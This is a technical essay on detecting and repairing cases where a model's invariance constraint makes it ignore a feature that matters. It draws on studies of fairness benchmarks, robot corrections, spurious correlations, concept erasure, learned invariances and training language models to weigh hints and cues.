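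Good pairs are hard to write, as the fairness questions of Wang and colleagues show. Their legal questions come from 66 scenarios that an author with legal training collected from American case law and reworded about 15 times each. If a model treats all the wordings of a scenario alike, a tester learns no more from 1,000 such questions than from 66. The margin of error on a score near 50% is then about 12 points instead of 3. Wang and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated their margins.

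The wording of the prompt can matter even more than it did for GPT-5.5. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, the small model Llama 3.2 3B recognised between 1.5% and 44.4% of the real differences on the harmful phrases set, depending on the prompt. A tester who used only one prompt could therefore have concluded either that the model missed nearly all the differences or that it often recognised them.

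A wrong answer on a differing pair doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, since it may lack the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues left out the factual fairness questions for this reason. They also tested whether models could represent a relevant difference internally. They told each model either that a group difference mattered or that it didn't, and found the 100 neurons in each layer that reacted most strongly in each direction. When they switched off the neurons associated with relevant differences, the share of such differences that the models recognised fell by 17% on average, far more than when they switched off random neurons. These models therefore seem able to represent relevant differences. But the researchers chose the neurons by how they reacted when the model was told the answer, so the neurons may mainly carry out that instruction rather than detect the difference.

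The largest weakness is that someone has to think of the pairs, and an overseer who believes a feature never matters won't write any in which it does. Pairs are more likely to expose a mistake if they come from people who don't share the belief, from recorded outcomes, or from cases where constrained and unconstrained models disagreed.

### Corrections that look irrational

People often correct the systems they use, and sometimes none of a system's features can explain the correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats such a correction as a sign that the system lacks a feature the person cares about, though a developer might dismiss it as noise.

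In their experiments, people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot could explain a movement by three features: its efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. It assumed that the probability of a movement x was proportional to

exp(−β · θᵀΦ(x))

where Φ(x) lists the movement's costs on the three features, θ gives the weight the person puts on each, and β measures how consistently the person acts on those weights. At β = 0 the person moves at random. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, so the robot had to find some weights to fit every movement. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β along with the weights. If some set of weights explains the movement well, β is high for those weights. If β is low for every set, the robot probably lacks the right feature.

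Twelve people demonstrated movements for four tests:

- **The robot knew the feature.** When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right explanation with high confidence.
- **The robot lacked the feature.** When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every explanation, as it should have.
- **A known feature hid the missing one.** From another starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.
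- **People demonstrated a known feature imperfectly.** To keep the cup close to the table, the formula favoured lowering it at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration left the robot unsure, although all 12 together led it to the right answer.

The method can therefore miss a feature that varies with a known one, and it can raise a false alarm when people don't act as the formula expects. More varied demonstrations reduce both problems but don't remove them. Bobu and colleagues also expect that a robot with more features to choose from will more easily explain away a person's behaviour.

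For pushes on a moving robot, they used a quicker estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. The estimate assumes that people don't waste effort. If someone's squared effort is 10 where 9 would have been enough, the push fits the known features well. If a squared effort of 2 would have been enough, β̂ is only an eighth as large, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

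Suppose a robot's model includes the cup's distance from the table but not its angle, and a person twists the cup upright. The twist also moves the cup up or down a little. A robot that learns equally from every push will infer that the person wants a different height. In a study with 12 people, robots that gave little weight to pushes their features explained poorly ended up closer to the intended movement than robots that learned equally from every push. When the model did include the relevant feature, the two kinds of robot did about equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the robots that discounted poorly explained pushes. They didn't find that these robots understood the task significantly better, which is unsurprising, since ignoring a twist doesn't teach a robot to hold a cup upright.

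A correction that no known feature explains is worth investigating for an overseer looking for mistakes. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person could stop and ask. In the later *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

### Telling a useful feature from a shortcut

All of these checks can also flag a shortcut. In the photographs of cows and camels, pasture predicts the label and may well predict the errors of a model that ignores backgrounds. A model that uses pasture will probably do better on similar photographs. A positive result shows that the feature carries information in these data, which is not by itself a reason to restore it.

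The next step is to measure the feature's effect separately in each domain. An average gap of 8 points might come from gaps of 7, 8 and 9 points in three hospitals or from gaps of 20, 8 and −4. With 1,000 patients in each hospital, the standard error of each gap would be about 2.5 points, so the first set is consistent with a stable effect and the second is not. The overseer should make the same comparison for the kept features and for causal features, whose effects can also vary between domains.

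Stability in the domains at hand doesn't guarantee stability elsewhere. Ahuja and colleagues give a small example in which the label always equals a useful feature x, which is 0 or 1. A spurious feature s is also 0 or 1 and usually equals x, though how often varies between training domains. Consider a classifier that answers 1 whenever

x + 0.5s − 0.75 ≥ 0

The classifier that uses both x and s makes no mistakes in any training domain, because x alone decides its answer when s is 0 or 1. A classifier that uses only x is equally accurate, so comparing errors across these domains can't distinguish the two. But if s is 2 in a new domain, the first classifier answers 1 even when x is 0. Adding more training domains where s is 0 or 1 would not expose the problem.

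The theory is more encouraging for linear regression, but it requires many training domains. Ahuja and colleagues restate a result of Arjovsky and colleagues that guarantees success in new domains if, among other conditions, the number of training domains is more than twice the number of input dimensions. A model with 20 inputs would need at least 41 domains, such as hospitals or schools, and few overseers have that many.

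Data from a few domains can't settle whether the feature matters, so the overseer also needs to know why it predicts the outcome. In the earlier pneumonia example, asthma might predict survival in every hospital that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, but the link would fail once a model used it to send them home. Comparing past records between those hospitals would not reveal this, but anyone who knew that intensive care explained the survival could have predicted the failure.

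People easily invent plausible reasons, so an explanation is more convincing if it makes a testable prediction. Zink and colleagues think that family history predicted cancer poorly for Black participants because it was often missing from their records. If they are right, the difference between groups should shrink at clinics that ask every patient about family history and check the answers. For the cow photographs, the overseer can test the explanation by collecting pictures of cows on sand. In both cases, the overseer looks for data where the proposed explanation and its rival would lead to different results.

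### When nobody recorded the feature

Most of these checks need a record of the feature. Suppose that 20% of patients carry an unrecorded trait that gives them a 60% risk of a complication, while everyone else has a risk of 10%. The overall risk is 20%. If the trait is unrelated to anything in the records, no model using those records can do better than predicting 20% for everyone, and the errors of that prediction look like pure chance.

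An overseer may notice that the trait matters when the model moves to another setting. In a hospital where 40% of patients have the trait, the overall risk is 30%, so the model's predictions will be 10 points too low. The overseer can tell from this error that something has changed, but not what, because different treatment or a different way of recording complications could produce the same error.

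Experts who can see a discarded feature may also act on it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals use a standard score to estimate how serious such bleeding is. It combines nine features, including blood pressure and pulse, but leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The test checked whether doctors' decisions to admit patients drew on information that the nine features didn't contain.

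Comparing accuracy would have suggested that the discarded features didn't matter. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

Alur and colleagues instead paired patients who were identical on all nine features and checked how swapping the two patients' admission decisions would change the number of mistakes. A swap changes that number only if the doctors admitted just one of the patients and just one had a bad outcome. Of 1,000 pairs, 44 met both conditions. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of them and the other patient in 2. If the doctors had known nothing relevant beyond the nine features, the split should have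 been about even.

So doctors can make worse decisions than they would by following a simple score and still know something that the score leaves out. The test doesn't identify what they know, which might be whether the patient takes blood thinners or how ill the patient looked. It is also harder to use when many features are recorded, because few patients are then alike on all of them.

A more serious problem is that a decision can affect the outcome. One of the bad outcomes was an urgent procedure that only a patient in hospital can have. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and that they also counted it as a bad outcome if a patient who had been sent home was readmitted within 30 days. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't eliminate it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are supposed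 to affect students' results, so a link between the two that the records can't explain could reflect expert judgment but doesn't establish it.

These traces appear only if the trait varies between settings or somebody acts on it. Otherwise, the existing records look the same whether a hidden trait or chance determines the outcome, and the overseer can find out which only by measuring something new, as Beck and colleagues did with the stroma around breast tumours.

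## Can an ignored feature be restored, or the constraint made safer?

Once an overseer knows that a discarded feature mattered, the work needed to restore it depends on how much of the feature the model still encodes. A network's last layer turns the final activations into an answer. If those activations still encode the feature, training a new last layer may be enough. If they don't, the overseer has to retrain more of the network. If someone deleted the feature from the training data, the overseer must first collect it again.

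### Is the information still there?

Researchers look for a feature in a model's activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from them. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) uses probes on versions of BERT trained for natural language inference and fact-checking. Inference models tend to predict that the first sentence entails the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. The usual remedy is to train a weak model that learns this shortcut, then train the main model to focus on the examples the weak model gets wrong.

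On test examples designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, an ordinary BERT trained on the MNLI collection scored 39%, and eight debiased versions scored 53% to 75%. Yet a linear probe could detect the overlap more accurately in the debiased models (91% to 94%) than in the ordinary one (89%). In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the shortcut tended to be easier to detect in models that resisted it better. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and there were exceptions. On another collection, SNLI, the overlap was harder to detect in two of the seven debiased models than in the ordinary one.

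A model may need to recognise a shortcut to discount it, which would explain the result. But these methods never required the output to stay the same when the overlap changed, so stricter constraints may remove more information about the feature. Networks trained to ignore objects pasted onto photographs could hardly name those objects even with a new last layer, but the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on quarter turns kept some information about orientation. After consistency training, chat models still used the attention heads that carry users' hints to the answer.

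An overseer therefore can't use the output or the type of constraint alone to infer what the activations contain. Training a probe takes little compute, and the overseer can compare its accuracy with that of a probe on a matched model trained without the constraint.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed how much retraining only a network's last layer can achieve. In one test, they used pictures of land birds and water birds, with backgrounds that matched the bird in 95% of the training examples. An ordinary network scored 74% on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94% on its worse class, nearly as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds. The original network had learned to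 recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

The researchers then discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common.

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
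| Natural language inference | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

This matched the best existing methods with far less computing. It lowered average accuracy by up to 5 points and required a set of examples with both the label and the shortcut recorded. To repair a blind spot, the overseer would need a similar set in which the discarded feature matters.

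The evidence is indirect for that purpose, because nobody had trained these networks to ignore the birds. Another of their experiments shows what happens when a network can predict every training label without learning a feature. Each picture had a digit above a car or a truck, and the vehicle determined the label. A new last layer couldn't reliably recover the vehicle when the digit also predicted the label perfectly in training, but it could when the digit predicted the wrong label in just 1% of the training pictures.

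A new last layer may restore only part of the feature, even where it works. A standard ImageNet network classified 21% of pictures by shape rather than texture when the two conflicted. A new last layer, trained on pictures stripped of their usual texture, raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer can help the groups on which the model performs worst but leaves it susceptible to spurious features.

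A last layer also only adds up weighted activations, so if a feature matters because it changes the meaning of another, as race did with family history of cancer, the last layer can use that interaction only if earlier layers have already combined the two.

### What erasure leaves behind

LEACE edits the activations directly, so undoing it is simple if the original network still exists. The overseer leaves out the edit and retrains anything fitted to the edited activations. While the edit is in place, erasing something the model needs can make its predictions much worse. *LEACE* describes an experiment that removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. The loss of one model, LLaMA 7B, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing an equally large random part of the activations had no measurable effect.

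The formula removes only what a linear predictor could recover. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and the concept is whether they match. Each activation averages zero whether or not they match, so LEACE changes nothing, but multiplying the two recovers the concept perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear predictor without also damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

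Even linear models can recover some of what the overseer wanted to remove. In a test on short biographies, erasing gender from BERT's activations lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations. This is probably because the erasure formula equalises the average activations of women and men overall but not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws this distinction for embeddings from current foundation models.

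*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that two groups can have the same average score even though members of one usually outscore members of the other. If every man scores 0, nine in ten women score 1 and the tenth scores −9, both groups average zero, yet a random woman outscores a random man 90% of the time. The paper describes a variant called SPLINCE, which equalises the averages while preserving the activations' covariance with the task's label. This protects some of the information the task needs, but only if the overseer has chosen the right label.

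### Learning how much invariance the data support

Instead of repairing a mistaken constraint, an overseer can use a design in which a mistake does less damage. One option is to choose which transformations to consider but let training decide how far to apply them. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, call their version Augerino. For rotation, it minimises the average of

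ℓ(f(R_φ x), y) − λθ²

where R_φ x is the picture x turned by a random angle φ between −θ and θ, y is its label and ℓ is the usual loss. Training adjusts θ along with the network's weights. The second term rewards a wider range of angles. As long as the extra rotation is harmless, the loss hardly changes and θ grows. When a 6 starts to look like a 9, the loss rises sharply and θ stops growing.

The method found the right range of rotations in three different tests. With digits shown at every angle, it learned to use all rotations. With two video game characters, labelled by character and by whether they were upright, it learned a range of about 45° in either direction. When the task was to predict how far a photograph of a face had been turned, the range shrank almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.6% without augmentation, 92.6% with a standard set of augmentations and 93.8% with Augerino.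 The 93.8% result required four altered copies of each picture at every training step. With one copy, accuracy was 92.2%, slightly below the standard set.

*Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out that Augerino uses the same range for every input, and proposes learning a separate range for each class. A single range for digits has to be narrow enough for a 6, although a 0 could be turned much further. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) reproduced the experiment with the game characters using a related method, but the method missed the correct angle when it used Augerino's reward for wider ranges.

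Benton and colleagues found that the size of λ made little difference in their tests, but those tests had blind spots that affected many examples. In the earlier case, where ignoring a feature raised the average loss by only 0.01 bits, a reward worth more than that would outweigh the increase, and the model would learn to ignore the feature. The method also can't correct an overseer's mistake that is already in the labels.

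### Keeping a separate copy of each feature

If nobody yet knows what a model will be used for, the designer can keep one representation that ignores all the chosen features and others that each stay sensitive to one of them. Xiao and colleagues did this for colour, orientation and texture. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies the idea to music. With changes of pitch and speed, for example, one output would ignore both, a second only speed, and a third only pitch. Each output has its own contrastive loss, but all three are computed from the same activations, which must therefore retain information about both pitch and speed.

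A later user can then choose which outputs to rely on without retraining the network. The designer has to add outputs and losses, and must name the features in advance, so a feature nobody thought of gets no output of its own. The user can also choose badly, because restoring a feature such as texture helps with some pictures and hurts with others.

### Using an unstable feature where it proves reliable

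A feature may be useful in every setting but mean something different in each. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a way to keep it without collecting labels in the new setting. Like robust self-training, the method uses one model's predictions as labels for another:

1. Train a model on features whose link to the label is the same in every training domain.
2. In the new domain, use that model's probabilities to draw a provisional label for each example.
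3. Train a second model to predict the provisional labels from the unstable feature.
4. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels, then combine the two models.

For a label that is 0 or 1, the correction is

P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where U is the unstable feature, Y the true label and Ŷ the provisional one. ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of true 0s and 1s that get the right provisional label, which the method can estimate from the first model's probabilities.

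Suppose half the labels are 1 and shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Provisional labels drawn from the shape model's probabilities are then right 62.5% of the time. If 60% of the red digits in a new domain get a provisional 1, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.9, so 90% of red digits are truly 1s. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does. If a digit is red but its shape favours 0 at odds of 3 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1 in favour of 1.

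On coloured digits like these, where the link between colour and label had reversed since training, a model trained in the ordinary way had 27.9% accuracy. The model with only stable features scored 70.6%, and adding colour in this way raised that to 88.1%. A model trained on labelled examples from the new domain scored 89.9%. Adapting added 2 to 3 points on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and all the methods did about equally well on Camelyon17, a medical collection.

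The method needs a stable feature that predicts the label at least slightly, probabilities that match the true rates, and unlabelled data from the new domain. The theory also assumes that the two kinds of feature are independent among examples with the same label. If both come from the same faulty instrument, they may share errors, and the second model could count a repeated error as further evidence. The method still worked in one simulation that broke this assumption, raising accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%.

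### Cues that are right half the time

Consistency training mostly used wrong hints, so ignoring every hint was a good strategy. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on two-option questions that included a claim such as "90% of people choose B". The claim was correct half the time, and the models were rewarded for answering correctly whether the claim was right or wrong. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen3-4B, answered correctly.

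| Questions | No cue | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects, before training | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| New subjects, after training | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| Trained subjects, before training | 66.2% | 71.3% | 63.3% |
| Trained subjects, after training | 80.8% | 78.3% | 68.7% |

The results from the two test sets don't establish that the trained model learned which cues to follow. It appeared selective in new subjects, where correct cues still raised its accuracy by 7.5 points and wrong ones lowered it by only 1.1. But on new questions from the subjects used in training, correct cues lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and wrong ones lowered it by 12.1. Some of the difference between the sets may be chance, because the second had only 246 questions.

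The balance between correct and wrong cues in training mattered. Before training, the model kept its answer 90.4% of the time when the cue was correct. Training on wrong cues alone lowered this to 71.2%, while balanced training left it at 89.7%. In another test, truthful endorsements from authorities raised accuracy by 7.3 points before balanced training and 12.7 points afterwards.

The rewards were less balanced than the cues. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus 0.5 if the cue was wrong. Following a wrong cue lost 0.5 points, and rejecting a correct one lost 0.3. A model with no idea of the answer would average 0.25 points by following the cue and 0.6 by opposing it. To earn the most points, it should choose the suggested option only when it is more than about 61% sure of it. Wang and colleagues intended the model to ignore the cue, but these rewards favour mildly distrusting it.

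Ignoring these cues is the right lesson only because they were no more accurate than guessing. To teach a model when to trust a cue, a developer would need training cues that vary in reliability and prompts that indicate how reliable each cue is, for example by including the source's track record.

### Teaching both resistance and acceptance

Another option is to train on examples of both good and bad persuasion. Gupta and colleagues cite Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion, whereas preference training could teach it when to accept. They also cite a benchmark by Yang and Yeung (2026) on which ordinary supervised training on the same target answers did not teach this. Because output matching is also supervised training, the benchmark result may help explain why Gupta and colleagues' correctness-aware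 targets failed.

A preference pair can contrast giving way with changing an answer for a good reason. This is promising but unreliable, since the combined training by Ma and colleagues often improved one behaviour while worsening the other. The developer also has to know which persuasion the model should have accepted, and if they misjudge the evidence, the labels may be wrong.

### When a hard constraint is still better

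If the invariance is certain, learning it from data wastes effort. The energy of an isolated molecule, for example, doesn't depend on which way it faces. When Benton and colleagues predicted a molecular energy level, the average error was 52.7 millielectronvolts without augmentation, 38.3 with Augerino, which learns invariances from data, and 36.5 with rotations and shifts chosen by hand. On rotated digits, Augerino reached 98.9% accuracy, and the only better result that Benton and colleagues knew of came from a network with the correct symmetry built in. A physical law is a much stronger reason for such a constraint than an overseer's impression that a feature is unimportant.

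A hard constraint also makes sense when people can easily manipulate the feature. Suppose using a feature raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 85% on honest cases but lowers it to 30% when someone fakes the feature. Using it then improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 1 case in 11 is faked. Past records are a poor guide to that share because it may rise once people learn that faking works. A partial penalty on the model's use of the feature still leaves some reward for faking. A model that cannot respond to the feature at all leaves none, but it loses the 5 points of accuracy on honest cases.

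The third case is a feature that a law or an institution forbids the model to use. Better accuracy doesn't justify restoring it, though the overseer should still measure what harm the ban does and to whom. Information about the feature that survives in the activations is a danger here, because a later developer could train a new last layer that uses it. The biographies show that this can happen unintentionally, so the overseer should repeat the checks after every retraining and include nonlinear probes.
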